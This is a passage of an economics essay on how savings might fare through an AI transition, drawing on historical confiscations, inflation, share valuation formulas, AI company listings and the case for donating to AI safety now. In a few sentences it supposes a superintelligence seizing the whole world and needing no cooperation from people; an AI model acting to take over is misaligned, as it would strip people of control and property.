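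Historical records can also make investing look safer than it was, because failed markets often leave no data, a problem called survivorship bias. Suppose 100 markets each have an even chance of doubling or halving, and the ones that halve close and disappear from the records. Someone who studied the survivors would conclude that shares always double, although the average market gained only 25 per cent. *Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History* (Goetzmann, 2000) describes a model in which prices wander randomly around a trend and a market vanishes if its prices ever hit a floor. The higher the floor, the more the survivors' returns exceed what investors could have expected.

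The size of the bias depends on how much owners in failed markets lost. According to NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), a summary of an early draft by Jorion and Goetzmann, an index that followed each market only since its last interruption returned 5.35 per cent a year. When failed markets were included, on the assumption that they lost half their value, the return was 4.74 per cent. Over 75 years, $1 grows to about $50 at the first rate and $32 at the second.

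The published article assumed a 75 per cent loss. In *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse*, Białkowski and Ronn (2014) think even this is too low, because people without civil rights can't freely spend what they own. They count every loss of such rights as a total loss for shareholders. Under this rule, $1 invested outside the United States in 1921 grew to $47 by 1996, not adjusted for inflation, compared with $102 when they used Jorion and Goetzmann's method. The rule is harsh, since it treats the German occupation of Denmark as a total loss, although most Danish shareholders still had their shares in 1945. Białkowski and Ronn accept that it gives an upper bound on the damage.

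Their list of breaks can be used to estimate how often breaks happen, whatever the owners lost. It has 13 breaks across 38 countries, whose markets were open for a combined total of about 2,400 years. That is roughly one break per 180 years of trading. At a steady rate, a saver would have had a 15 per cent chance of experiencing a break in 30 years. But the rate was far from steady, with 12 of the 13 breaks between 1933 and 1944.

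Nine of the 13 markets later reopened. Those in Czechoslovakia, Egypt, Hungary and Poland stayed closed for decades. Adding Russia in 1917 and China in 1949, for which Białkowski and Ronn had no prices, makes it nine out of 15, or 60 per cent. Someone who expects the transition to be a break of this kind would therefore set *h* at 0.6 or less. However, all nine markets reopened only after the Allies had liberated or defeated the country. If a superintelligence took over the whole world, there would be no outside army to restore the old owners.

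Share prices gave little warning of which markets would close:

| Market | Fall from its level in February 1938 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| France | 22.9% | Defeat and occupation in 1940 |
| Poland | 23.2% | No stock market for over half a century |
| Sweden | 36.3% | Survived, and by May 1945 was 12% above its 1938 level |
| United Kingdom | 55.1% | Survived, and by May 1945 was 3% above its 1938 level |

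The two markets that survived had fallen further than the two that didn't. The figures in Jorion and Goetzmann's draft are slightly more hopeful, since markets that disappeared had fallen by 27 per cent in the year before, compared with 16 per cent for those that recovered. But an investor who sold after every fall of 27 per cent would have sold British shares near the start of a long recovery.

*Stocks for the Long Run* (Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty, 2021) simulated 30-year investments by drawing at random from about 2,700 years of returns in 39 developed countries, including years of war, revolution and closed exchanges. An investor in a single country's shares had a 12.1 per cent chance of ending with less purchasing power than she started with. American data alone would put that chance at 1.2 per cent. In the worst 1 per cent of cases, $1 shrank to 14 cents or less, and in the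 best 5 per cent it grew to at least $23.30. These figures combine *h* and *R*, because they include both confiscated shares and shares that did badly.

A share can also be worthless to one owner and valuable to another. Investment Officer, a financial news site, reports that a 2026 yearbook of investment returns counts Russian shares as a total loss in 1917 and in 2022. In 2022, foreign investors could no longer sell their shares, but the companies kept operating and Russians kept trading the shares.

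### Two cents on the dollar, seventy years late

On 8 February 1918, the Soviet government repudiated every bond the tsars' government had issued. French savers were among the main victims. According to International Viewpoint's *Russian loans never die* (2017), 1.6 million people in France declared holdings the following year. Some of their money had gone into a railway to Donetsk, and some had refinanced debts from Russia's war with Japan.

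The bonds went on trading until the 1990s. Oosterlinck calls this a "multidimensional peso problem" in *Why Do Investors Still Hope*. A peso problem is a price that looks wrong because investors allow for an unlikely event that never happens. Several such events could have rescued the bondholders. For example, the Bolsheviks might have lost the civil war, or countries that broke away from Russia might have taken on part of its debt. If four independent rescues each had a 10 per cent chance, a bond would have had about a 34 per cent chance of paying something. The bondholders' hopes mostly failed, and savers who hope that a new order will honour their claims are reasoning similarly.

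In a 1986 settlement, the Soviet Union let Britain compensate British claimants from imperial Russian assets frozen in British banks, which covered about 2 per cent of the debt. France settled later. The Moscow Times' *France Moves to Settle Tsarist Debts* reports that France had claimed some $30 billion for 400,000 holders, and that Russia agreed to pay $400 million, or 1.3 per cent. French holders had 4 million bonds, according to The Independent, so they received about $100 per bond, nearly 80 years after the Bolsheviks repudiated the debt. Some holders kept suing, but a court dismissed their claims in 2015 because Russia had sovereign immunity, as explained in Cleary Gottlieb's *Dismissal of Suit Brought Against the Russian Federation by French Holders*, an account by Russia's own lawyers.

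Russia had a practical reason to pay at all, because the deal allowed it to issue new bonds in France. A government that wants to borrow again has some reason to satisfy its old lenders, but one that could build whatever it needed with its own robots would not have that reason.

The repudiation was extreme even for a revolution. A 2018 review in La Vie des idées of Oosterlinck's later book on the French bondholders calls it exceptionally radical. The figure of two cents on the dollar is therefore better evidence of what happens when new rulers reject the old order on principle than of what happens in defaults generally.

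### German savers in the great inflation

A claim can also become worthless even if the debtor keeps every promise. Someone with 100,000 marks in a German bank in 1914 was rich. She could still withdraw all 100,000 in November 1923, but a dollar then cost 4.2 trillion marks, so they were worth a few millionths of a cent. Financial History (2022) counts people who had "prudently" chosen bank deposits and war bonds among the big losers.

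Their losses benefited borrowers. Suppose a farmer owned land worth 100,000 marks and owed 60,000 on a mortgage, so that his share of the farm's value was 40 per cent. After prices rose 100-fold, the land would sell for about 10 million marks, but he would still owe only 60,000. His share would then be more than 99 per cent, and the lender's loan would have lost nearly all its real value. *The Debt-Inflation Channel* (2024), a study of about 700 German firms, finds the same transfer in business. By 1922, inflation had wiped out the firms' old debts, which benefited shareholders in the companies that had borrowed most.

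Even so, shares did badly. Having no debt does little to help a company's shares if investors doubt that it will earn anything. According to Financial History, share prices rose about 13-fold in paper marks from 1914 to July 1922, while the price of gold rose 140-fold. Measured in gold, shares had therefore kept about 9 per cent of their value, before counting dividends. By October 1922, all the shares in the Daimler Motor Company were worth only as much as 327 of its cars.

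Many shareholders then made things worse by selling. In *Inflation and Individual Investors' Behavior*, Braggion, von Meyerinck and Schaub studied more than 2,000 clients of a German bank between 1920 and 1924. Clients who faced higher local inflation bought fewer shares or sold more, and this effect was strongest among less sophisticated clients. The higher the inflation, the more they lost by selling. Some probably had to sell to buy essentials such as food, and shares that survived the inflation were no use to people who had already sold them.

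Landowners fared best, though they didn't keep all their gains. A 1925 law restored 25 per cent of the original gold value of many mortgages and a much smaller share of the value of government bonds. Lenders got something back because the state still had elections and courts they could use.

Germany was an extreme example of a common pattern. In *The Long-Horizon Returns of Stocks, Bonds, and Bills* (2021), Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty estimate the chance that an investment in a developed country will lose purchasing power over 30 years, using data from 38 countries. The chance was 13 per cent for domestic shares, 27 per cent for government bonds and 37 per cent for bills, which are short-term loans to governments and the nearest thing to cash that earns interest.

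### Landed fortunes in the Industrial Revolution

British landowners kept their titles through industrialisation, and at first many of them grew richer. Growing towns needed food, which pushed up farm rents, and some estates had coal under them. But in the last quarter of the nineteenth century, railways and steamships brought cheap grain from America. Wheat prices fell by more than half in about 20 years, and rents on many wheat-growing estates fell by a quarter or more. Parliament also began to tax inheritances more heavily, and by 1919 the top rate was 40 per cent.

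Landowners' wealth fell much further relative to everyone else's. Thomas Piketty estimates that British farmland was worth about four times the country's yearly income around 1700 and is worth only a small fraction of it today. The exceptions were mostly landowners whose land happened to be in the right place. The Grosvenor family owned fields that became Mayfair and Belgravia, two of the most expensive districts in London, and is still among the richest in Britain.

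The owners of a declining industry can still do well. *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) reports that railways made up 63 per cent of the American stock market in 1900 and less than 1 per cent now. Yet railway shares have beaten their newer competitors and, since 1900, the American market as a whole. If the railways' value rises from 63 to 630 while new companies bring the whole market from 100 to 100,000, the railways' share of the market falls to 0.6 per cent. But their owners' holdings are worth ten times as much, and the owners have also collected dividends.

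This is encouraging for savers who expect to own a shrinking share of an economy full of AI companies. But survivorship bias affects these figures too, because they start in 1900, a few years after railways with about a quarter of America's track had gone bankrupt. The change was also slow enough that a landowner in 1850 had decades to sell fields and buy railway shares, and many did. An AI transition might give owners only a few years.

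### Families that recovered

A family may recover even after the law stops recognising its claim to property. In *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021) studied white Southern families after the American Civil War. Abolition freed about four million people, and slaveholders received no compensation. The study compared households that had been equally wealthy in 1860 but had held different amounts of that wealth in slaves. By 1870, households that had owned more slaves had lost substantially more wealth. Their sons had almost caught up by 1900, and their grandsons had fully caught up by 1940. In an earlier version of the paper, the grandsons had overtaken their peers in education and occupation.

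The sons caught up with comparison families that had lived through the same lost war, so they weren't necessarily as rich as their fathers had been in 1860. Sons of former slaveholders married into other former slaveholding families, and these connections seem to have helped them recover more than inherited skills or a talent for business did.

China's Communists tried much harder to destroy the old elite's advantages. *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) found that grandchildren of the pre-revolutionary elite earned 16 per cent more and had completed over 11 per cent more years of schooling than people whose grandparents had not belonged to the elite. It also found that elite families had passed on knowledge, skills and values, and that their kinship networks had survived.

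NBER's *Riches to Rags and Back Again* gives the example of Guangyu Huang, whose grandfather was a rich landlord in Guangdong and lost most of his property in the 1950s. Huang's father had no schooling and made a poor living extracting persimmon oil. Huang collected rubbish as a child, won a place at a prestigious university and became one of the richest men in China. His success did not help his grandfather and father during their years of poverty. A saver who wants to pay for her own old age can't rely on her grandchildren's success, though the prospect of it may comfort her if she cares mainly about them.

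If human skill had no market value, families would lose much of their ability to recover in this way. An engineer's daughter in 1960s China could learn mathematics at home even after officials had taken the family's house, and decades later an employer would pay her to use it. After AGI, someone like her could still learn mathematics, but a machine would do the work for less than she needs to live on. Educated families would keep some advantage in jobs where customers insist on a human, and perhaps in politics.

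Connections might last longer, because they don't depend on wages, but they are valuable only if the other people have something to share. Southern families who lost their slaves could marry into families who still had land, because the government had left most land titles alone. If an AI had taken everything from everyone, marriage would bring no property. Connections would be most useful if a few people still controlled the machines, because knowing one of those people could decide how well a family lived.

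### What levelled fortunes in the past

In *The Great Leveler* (2025, first published in 2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that only violence and catastrophe have consistently reduced inequality. He identifies four such forces: revolutions, plagues, the collapse of states, and wars that mobilise whole populations.

The weak point in Scheidel's argument is the claim that only violence levels fortunes. According to *Review of Walter Scheidel's The Great Leveler* (2019), the strongest supporting cases are the Second World War and the Russian and Chinese revolutions. These cases can show that violence levels fortunes, but not that nothing else does. Most Latin American countries, for instance, became somewhat less unequal in the 2000s without a war or a revolution. Hoyer, in *Pulling a Little Optimism Out of a Very Grim Account*, admires the book's scope and erudition but finds its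 central message "disheartening".

Scheidel's thesis is about inequality, which can fall even when all owners keep their property. Suppose output is proportional to the square root of the product of the amount of land and the number of workers, and a plague kills a third of the workers. Wages then rise by 22 per cent, because each survivor has more land to work with. The rent on each acre falls by 18 per cent, so landlords become poorer even though they keep all their land.

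Plague levels fortunes by making workers scarce. If machines did the farming, a plague would leave rents roughly where they were, and each survivor would inherit more land. Wars that mobilise whole populations also level fortunes, partly because governments need millions of soldiers and feel obliged to tax the rich who stay at home. Governments with robot armies would not feel that obligation. If human labour lost its value, two of Scheidel's four forces would become much weaker. The other two, revolution and state collapse, would remain, and they are the ones that most often destroy claims to wealth outright.

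### What none of these cases includes

New rulers have usually needed some of the people they defeated. The Bolsheviks put tens of thousands of former tsarist officers into the Red Army, and they soon allowed private trade again because people could not get enough food without it. Owners could also bribe the people who enforced the new rules, persuade them or marry into their families. A superintelligence with its own robots would not need help from the people it defeated, and it might be impossible to bribe.

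Past disasters also left much of the world untouched. Białkowski and Ronn calculate that violations of basic rights affected up to 23.1 per cent of the world's stock market in the early and mid-1940s. Someone who owned shares everywhere would have kept more than three quarters of her holdings, even if she had lost everything in the affected countries. A singularity could reach every country at about the same time, and owning foreign shares would then protect investors much less.

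Researchers cannot correct for survivorship bias in the worst outcome, human extinction, because no historical record could include an event that killed everyone. They can find the prices of a stock market that closed in 1939 because some people lived through the war and kept the newspapers.

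## Which kinds of savings would be likeliest to keep their value?

German depositors kept all their legal claims in 1923, but their deposits became almost worthless, while landowners with mortgages gained. Even if courts honour all of today's claims through the transition, savers could fare very differently depending on what they own. In the formula for the worth of saving, *h* would be 1 for everybody, and the differences would come from *R*, the quantity of goods that each claim buys.

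### Cash and bonds

Cash and ordinary bonds provide fixed sums of money, so how much they can buy depends on prices. Cash would gain value if AI made prices fall, but central banks usually try to prevent that. If a central bank created enough money to keep prices rising by 2 per cent a year, however productive robots became, then after 30 years $100 in notes would buy only what $55 buys now.

Bonds also depend on interest rates. A 30-year zero-coupon bond makes a single payment when the 30 years are up. Suppose it will pay $100 in today's purchasing power. If investors want a real return of 2 per cent a year, they will pay

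100 / 1.02³⁰ ≈ $55

If faster growth raises the return they want to 8 per cent, they will pay only

100 / 1.08³⁰ ≈ $10

The bond has lost 82 per cent of its value, although its owner will still get the $100 if she waits. But if she had kept her $55 in short-term loans to the government and earned the new rate of 8 per cent for 30 years, she would have about $555. The same rise in rates would reduce the value of a ten-year bond by 44 per cent and that of a one-year bond by less than 6 per cent.

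Long-term bonds gain value if interest rates fall. In one of Caleb Maresca's models, the interest rate on safe assets drops to near zero during an AI boom because households fear being left out of it. A drop from 2 per cent to zero would raise the price of a 30-year zero-coupon bond by 81 per cent.

Some governments sell bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. These protect savers against general inflation, but not against a rise in the price of the particular things they want to buy. Suppose the official price index gives equal weight to manufactured goods and housing. If robots make manufactured goods 90 per cent cheaper while housing triples in price, the index rises by 55 per cent. The bond then pays 55 per cent more, which buys more than 15 times as many manufactured goods as before but only about half as much housing.

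### Why share prices could fall in a boom

A share should be worth the present value of all its future dividends. If next year's dividend is *D*, later dividends grow at a rate *g*, and investors require a return *r*, the price is

*P* = *D*/(1 + *r*) + *D*(1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*)² + … = *D*/(*r* − *g*)

as long as *r* is greater than *g*. Faster growth seems to make shares more valuable, since it makes *r* − *g* smaller. But under the Ramsey rule, faster growth also raises *r*, because people who expect to be much richer later want more compensation for waiting. Leaving out the risk of death, *r* equals *δ* + *σg*, so the ratio of price to dividend is

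*P*/*D* = 1 / (*δ* + (*σ* − 1)*g*)

With impatience *δ* at 1 per cent and *σ* at 2, the results are:

| Growth | Required return | Price divided by dividend |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 33 |
| 5% | 11% | 17 |
| 10% | 21% | 9 |

If investors suddenly learned that growth would be 10 per cent instead of 2, a share about to pay $3 would fall from $100 to $27. After 20 years, its yearly dividend would be about $20, compared with $4.50 at the old growth rate. Its price would take about 14 years to return to $100. A saver who had to sell before then could lose heavily despite the boom, while one who lived on the dividends would soon be better off. Trammell and Patel expect the dividends from an index fund to rise with automation but accept that share prices may fall.

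The direction of the effect depends on *σ*. If *σ* is 1, shares sell for 100 times their dividends at every growth rate, and if it is below 1, faster growth raises share prices. The formula also assumes that dividends and shareholders' consumption grow at the same rate. If shareholders' consumption grew by only 2 per cent a year, they would require a return of just 5 per cent, and companies whose dividends grew by 4 per cent a year would sell for 100 times their dividends.

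### Old companies and new ones

Today's listed companies may not be the ones that profit from an AI boom. Greenwood and Jovanovic (1999), in *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market*, argue that the American market fell from the late 1960s because investors expected old technologies to fade or give way to computers, and the companies that would profit from computers were not yet listed. Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001), in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, add that the prospect of new equipment immediately lowers the value of old equipment, years before anyone installs the new.

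The value of American shares fell from 113 per cent of yearly output in 1968 to 45 per cent in 1974, according to *Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000). It stayed near that level for a decade, then reached 132 per cent by 1996. Companies already trading in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the increase after 1981.

Jovanovic disputes the usual view that the jump in oil prices caused the crash of 1973 and 1974, because stocks in industries that used a lot of oil fell no further than others, while stocks in those that relied most on information technology fell furthest. This is decent evidence, but it comes from one episode. Blaming information technology also assumes that investors in 1973 had remarkable foresight, since Microsoft did not exist until 1975.

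Older companies lose some of their share of the stock market to newcomers even in quieter times. Jovanovic found that companies listed before 1935 lost about 2.2 per cent of their share each year until the early 1970s, and 3.4 per cent a year after 1974. A group of companies would lose half its share in 31 years at the first rate and in 20 at the second. A fund that buys every company as it lists avoids holding only the old ones, but it misses whatever the newcomers gained before listing.

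Buying the new companies early is risky too. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) offers an explanation of why their shares so often soar and then collapse. While a technology is small, its failure would hurt only the people who invested in it, and they can spread that risk across many companies. Once the whole economy is likely to adopt it, everyone's wealth depends on how well it works. Investors can't avoid that risk by diversifying, so they demand higher returns from all shares, especially the new ones. If they want 10 per cent a year instead of 5, a payment due in ten years is worth 37 per cent less today, even if its expected size hasn't changed.

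Two American episodes fit this account. From June 1853 to October 1857, as railways spread west, railway shares fell by 58 per cent and other shares by 34 per cent. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000, then lost all of that gain by October 2002, while older companies' shares rose and fell much less. Neither case proves the theory, because a financial panic also struck in 1857 and an ordinary bubble would produce much the same pattern. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) ranks the theory among the most successful attempts to improve on the explanation that "investors went crazy".

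Savers can't use the theory to decide when to sell. In the model, investors never expect prices to fall, because they can't know in advance which technologies the economy will adopt. Historians can see the pattern only because they look back at the technologies that succeeded.

### AI shares as insurance

Even a volatile share can be worth owning if it pays off when its owner needs money. An illustrator might lose her job in the same years that AI companies' profits soar, so owning their shares would partly insure her income. The same shares would add to the risk for an electrician who wires data centres, because he could lose both his job and his savings if the boom ended.

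In Chen's model, the typical household is in the illustrator's position, and its demand for insurance pushes up the price of AI shares. With a 1 per cent yearly chance of a singularity, AI shares sell for 26.5 times their dividends and other shares for 13.3 times. Buyers of AI shares therefore accept about half the dividend income in exchange for the insurance, receiving about $3.80 that year on every $100 invested, compared with about $7.50 from other shares.

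AI shares are useful as insurance against a singularity only if their owners survive it. If one singularity in five kills everyone, the ratio for AI shares in the model drops to 20.5, while other shares lose much less. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told prospective shareholders its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

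The government could also make the insurance unnecessary. In one of Chen's examples, a singularity raises total consumption tenfold but cuts the household's share to a twentieth of what it was, so the household consumes half as much as before. If the government then redistributes 30 per cent of the AI owners' consumption to the household, and wastes more than a quarter of that in the process, the household still ends up with 3.5 times its original consumption. A saver who had accepted low dividends for years to guard against poverty would have given up that income unnecessarily.

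The model assumes that AI shares as a group pay more after a singularity, but a saver benefits only if she owns shares in the companies that succeed. Competition between AI companies could also lower prices so that most of the gains go to their customers. The illustrator might then lose her job and receive little from her shares.

### Houses and land

For most families, a house matters more than shares. Property makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is almost uniquely unsuited to an automated economy because it doesn't help anyone make robots, chips or energy. Very rich people might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach, but they won't want an ordinary family home in Kansas City.

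Little of the price of a typical American home comes from the land itself, apart from its location. The median house costs as much as 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a home's value comes from the building, which wears out, and from being near other people. If there were no jobs, people would no longer pay to live near them, though they might still pay to live near friends and restaurants.

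Suppose a $400,000 house consists of a building worth $300,000 on a plot worth $100,000. If robots could put up the same building for $30,000, nobody would pay more than that for the old one. The plot would have to rise to $370,000 for the owner to break even.

Owners who stay in their homes have less to worry about, because a house shelters them whatever its price. Someone who has lost her wages but owns her home outright has no rent to pay. A house therefore protects against poverty better than its likely resale price suggests, as long as the owner can pay the property tax.

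Land could become very valuable if solar panels and robot factories covered much of the Earth. Trammell and Patel think that natural resources might eventually earn nearly all income, but that their share could stay low for a long time. People who bought land early would miss high returns elsewhere while they waited. In the example with 10 per cent growth, investors require a return of 21 per cent a year, which would turn $1 into about $300 over 30 years. Land whose price rose 100-fold in that time would be a poor investment unless it also earned a good rent. Governments that could no longer tax wages might also tax land heavily, because its owners can't move it abroad.

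### Can small savers buy into AI companies?

Trammell and Patel also argue that the best investments are increasingly closed to ordinary people. Much of a modern company's value lies in technology that outsiders find hard to judge and that the company doesn't want to reveal. Large private investors can investigate it before buying, so they will pay more than the public would. They pointed out in December 2025 that Americans could not invest directly in Elon Musk's xAI through a workplace retirement account, while the sultan of Oman could buy a stake.

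That example was out of date after about six months. SpaceX, which owns xAI (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026), sold shares to the public in June 2026. It set aside 30 per cent of them for individuals (Randall, *Anthropic IPO opens retail access to AI at scale*, 2026).

Anthropic followed on 19 November 2026 with the largest public share offering in history. It planned to reserve 15 to 20 per cent of the shares for individuals, compared with the usual 5 to 10 per cent at large technology companies. Yicai's *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the final figure at about 15 per cent. More than half of the roughly 1,200 institutions that applied got no shares, according to 中财网's *Anthropic“超级IPO”* (2026), from a Chinese financial site, whereas every customer of the broker Robinhood who wanted shares received at least one.

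However, individuals had missed the years of fastest growth. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they closed the first day at $97.17 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody's bragging about*). Someone who got $1,000 of shares at the offer price had $1,171 that evening. According to a headline beside Tully's article, the investment firm Sound Ventures had turned $435 million into a stake worth $7 billion, a 16-fold gain.

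At the offer price, Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion. Private investors had valued it at $965 billion months earlier, according to Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*. To grow another 16-fold, the company would have to be worth $24 trillion. That is possible in an AI boom, but the new shareholders are also taking a large risk. Morningstar analysts valued a share at $188 if things went well and $25 if they went badly, so a buyer at $83 could more than double her money or lose 70 per cent of it.

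Ordinary shareholders also have little influence over the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of share. If the figure of 15 per cent is right, individuals bought about $12 billion of shares in the offering, which is less than 1 per cent of the company.

The listing shows that small savers can buy into leading AI companies now, though late. It is weaker evidence that they could still do so after full automation. Anthropic had good reason to seek money from everyone, because it had committed to spending about $900 billion on computing power and related infrastructure. Trammell and Patel expect companies to lose interest in listing once a few people own nearly all wealth, because companies would then gain little by going public "to get access to everyone else's nickels".

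### OpenAI's limit on returns

OpenAI used to cap its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, a limit designed for a future in which AGI made them extremely rich. OpenAI said that it had agreed the limits with each investor in advance, that the limits also applied to employees, and that it expected to set lower caps in later funding rounds.

An investor's claim on OpenAI behaved like a share until it reached the cap, and like a fixed promise of money after that. If a $1 million investment grew 1,000-fold, the investor would get $100 million and the nonprofit $900 million. At 10,000-fold, the nonprofit would get 99 per cent. The cap would have made no difference if OpenAI had been very successful but returns had stayed below 100-fold. Inflation also lowers the real value of a cap fixed in dollars. After a 100-fold rise in prices, an investor who received 100 times her money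 would only have her original purchasing power back.

OpenAI also warned that it might merge with another organisation that shared its values, to avoid a dangerous race, even if investors then received nothing. So the contract allowed for OpenAI giving up its profits for safety, as well as for it making enormous profits.

How much an investor lost by accepting the cap depends on how quickly wellbeing levels off as wealth grows. If her whole fortune were in the company and her utility were logarithmic, going from 100 times her starting wealth to 1,000 times would add half as much wellbeing as the first 100-fold gain. If *σ* is 2, it would add less than a hundredth as much. An investor who valued money only as a way to live well might hardly have missed the returns above the cap.

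But later investors wanted conventional shares, and the reorganisation of October 2025 gave them shares with no upper limit on returns. The cap had lasted six years and was removed before it could limit any returns. The parties to a contract may renegotiate it as AGI comes closer, so a contract that mentions AGI is not necessarily a safer guide to who will get the money than one that doesn't.

### How each asset might fare

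The table below compares assets across four futures in which courts honour every claim. D marks a result that follows from arithmetic or the asset's terms, given that future. C marks a conjecture that depends on how markets, governments or companies behave. The safest assets mostly have Ds, while the ones that could make a saver rich mostly have Cs. The table is not investment advice.

| Asset | Growth and real interest rates jump | Consumer prices soar | Wages vanish and AI profits soar | AI disappoints |
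|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Misses the higher interest (D) | Loses most of its value (D) | Pays for essentials but doesn't grow (D) | Keeps its value if prices are stable (D) |
| Long fixed-rate bonds | Fall sharply (D) | Lose most of their value (D) | Could rise or fall with interest rates (C) | Gain if interest rates fall (D) |
| Short inflation-linked bonds | Dip, then earn the higher rate (D) | Keep up with the official index (D) | Pay as promised but don't share in the boom (D) | Pay as promised (D) |
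| Fund of all listed shares | Prices fall if *σ* is above 1, while dividends rise (D) | May do badly for years (C) | Gains, but misses private companies (C) | Falls, led by AI companies (C) |
| AI shares | May fall further than other shares (C) | May do badly for years (C) | Gain most, if the owner picked the winners (C) | Fall most (C) |
| Ordinary house | Still gives shelter (D), but its price lags (C) | Any fixed-rate mortgage shrinks in real terms (D) | Saves its owner rent (D) | Changes little (C) |
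| Land | May fall at first and soar much later (C) | Probably keeps its value (C) | Gains if machines need the site (C) | Changes little (C) |

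## Is money better used to influence the future before the event or after it?

Some people want money mainly to help others. They might hope to prevent human extinction, protect future minds from cruelty, or influence what humanity does with distant galaxies. They have to decide whether to give their money away before the transition or keep it until afterward.

### Why doing good may not level off

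A second house adds less to its owner's life than the first did, but a donor's second million dollars can do as much good as the first because it helps different people. If a treatment costs $100 and cures one child, $1 million cures 10,000 children and $2 million cures 20,000. For this donor, *σ* is 0, so a fund that grows 20-fold can do 20 times as much good.

Returns diminish for a cause as a whole because donors tend to fund the best projects first, but this barely affects a small donor. Suppose the good that a cause does rises with the logarithm of its total funding, and it already has $10 billion. Another $1 million would add 0.0001 units of good, which is almost exactly the donor's share of total funding, and $2 million would add 0.0002. By contrast, another $10 billion would add 0.69 units and $20 billion would add 1.10, so doubling a donation that large would do only 1.6 times as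 much good.

One commenter on Rudolf Laine's essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* thinks money will be useful after AGI for "scope sensitive" wants if the people who end up with power have different aims. Someone who wants to prevent suffering may find that the powerful already agree and will pay for it, while someone with an unusual plan for a galaxy would probably have to buy the galaxy.

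### Competing with billions or with trillions

Daniel Kokotajlo accepts that money will still be useful for altruistic and political aims after AGI, but he thinks each donor's savings will be a tiny share of the total. People and institutions are already saving perhaps a hundred trillion dollars, mostly out of habit, while he thinks only billions are going toward influencing how AGI turns out. A donor could use money now to lobby AI companies to change the documents that set out how their models should behave, or to promise certain rights to future beings.

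If $10 billion is competing to influence the future now, a donor with $1 million has a ten-thousandth of the total. If $100 trillion is competing later, her $1 million would be only a hundred-millionth. Investing won't close this gap unless her money grows faster than other people's.

The size of the gap depends on whose spending counts. *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk by the head of the funding platform Manifund, put yearly spending on AI in the hundreds of billions of dollars and on AI safety in the hundreds of millions. AI companies' own spending also affects what AI will be like. If the donor is competing with $500 billion, her share is 200 times as large now as it would be later, rather than 10,000 times.

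One reader doubted they had much control over AGI. Kokotajlo answered that anyone with little influence over AGI's development would have orders of magnitude less over society afterward. Scott Alexander makes the related point in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* that if the next few years are people's last chance to get rich, they are also their last chance to make a mark on the world.

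### What a million dollars could do

Another reader, who had advised savers to plan for long-lasting futures, thought Kokotajlo's comparison was too pessimistic about saving. A donor with $1 million owns two billionths of the world's $500 trillion. The reader guessed that good investments might roughly make up for the risk of confiscation, leaving the donor with a similar share after the transition.

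But not all other owners of wealth would be her rivals. Less than 3 per cent of income today goes to broadly altruistic purposes, and very little of that goes to impartial aims, which give equal weight to people wherever and whenever they live. If most owners care mainly about their own surroundings, an impartial donor could, for example, trade them her claim on Earth for a much larger claim on distant galaxies. She could also gain influence by waiting while less patient people spent their wealth. The reader thought she might end up with more than ten times the influence expected from her share of wealth.

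The reader then estimated what the same money could do now. Suppose donors will give $10 billion to AI safety before it is too late to change AI's direction, and another $10 billion would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. A donation of $1 million is a ten-thousandth of that extra $10 billion, so it would cut the risk by

10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶

The reader suggested that saving could be better if the cut were smaller than 10⁻⁸. On these numbers, giving now is about 100 times as good as saving.

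The calculation can be written more generally. Let Δ be the cut in extinction risk from another *G* dollars, let *W* be the world's wealth, and let *k* be the donor's later influence divided by her present share of wealth. Then

(good done by giving now) / (good done by saving) = Δ*W* / (*kG*)

The size of her own donation cancels out. With the reader's figures, Δ*W*/*G* is 500, so a break-even point of 10⁻⁸ means *k* is 5. If *k* were 10, as the reader's remarks about trade suggest, giving now would be only 50 times as good.

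The other inputs are even less certain. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, one speaker estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors have perhaps $400 billion in philanthropic assets. Much of this may go to other causes, but the table shows what would happen if it all went to AI safety and another $400 billion were needed to cut the risk by one percentage point.

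| Inputs, with *k* at 5 | Giving now, compared with saving |
|---|---|
| Another $10 billion cuts extinction risk by 1 percentage point | 100 times as good |
| Another $10 billion cuts it by 0.1 points | 10 times as good |
| Another $400 billion cuts it by 1 point | 2.5 times as good |
| Another $400 billion cuts it by 0.1 points | A quarter as good |

Saving is better only if both changes are made. Nobody has measured how much $10 billion of safety work reduces the risk of extinction, and an estimate could easily be ten times too high.

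The reader wanted to save at least some money. Under the formula, a small donor has no reason to split her money between giving before the transition and giving after it, because doubling her donation doubles the good it does in either period. Donors as a group do have a reason to split, since the first few billion dollars will probably go to the best projects.

Saving for influence also works best if shares of wealth last. In *Machine intelligence and capital*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on today's world. He sees a good chance that AI will change this, and that whoever owns resources shortly after human-level AI could affect the world for a very long time. If he is right, a small share could be worth having, but so could any chance to influence who gets the large shares.

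### The older case for patience

Philanthropists argued about whether to give now or later well before the recent advances in AI. In a 2020 interview, the economist Philip Trammell recommended investing money so that later donors can give more and know better how to use it (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020, *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more*). He thought these benefits outweighed the risks of financial loss and changing values.

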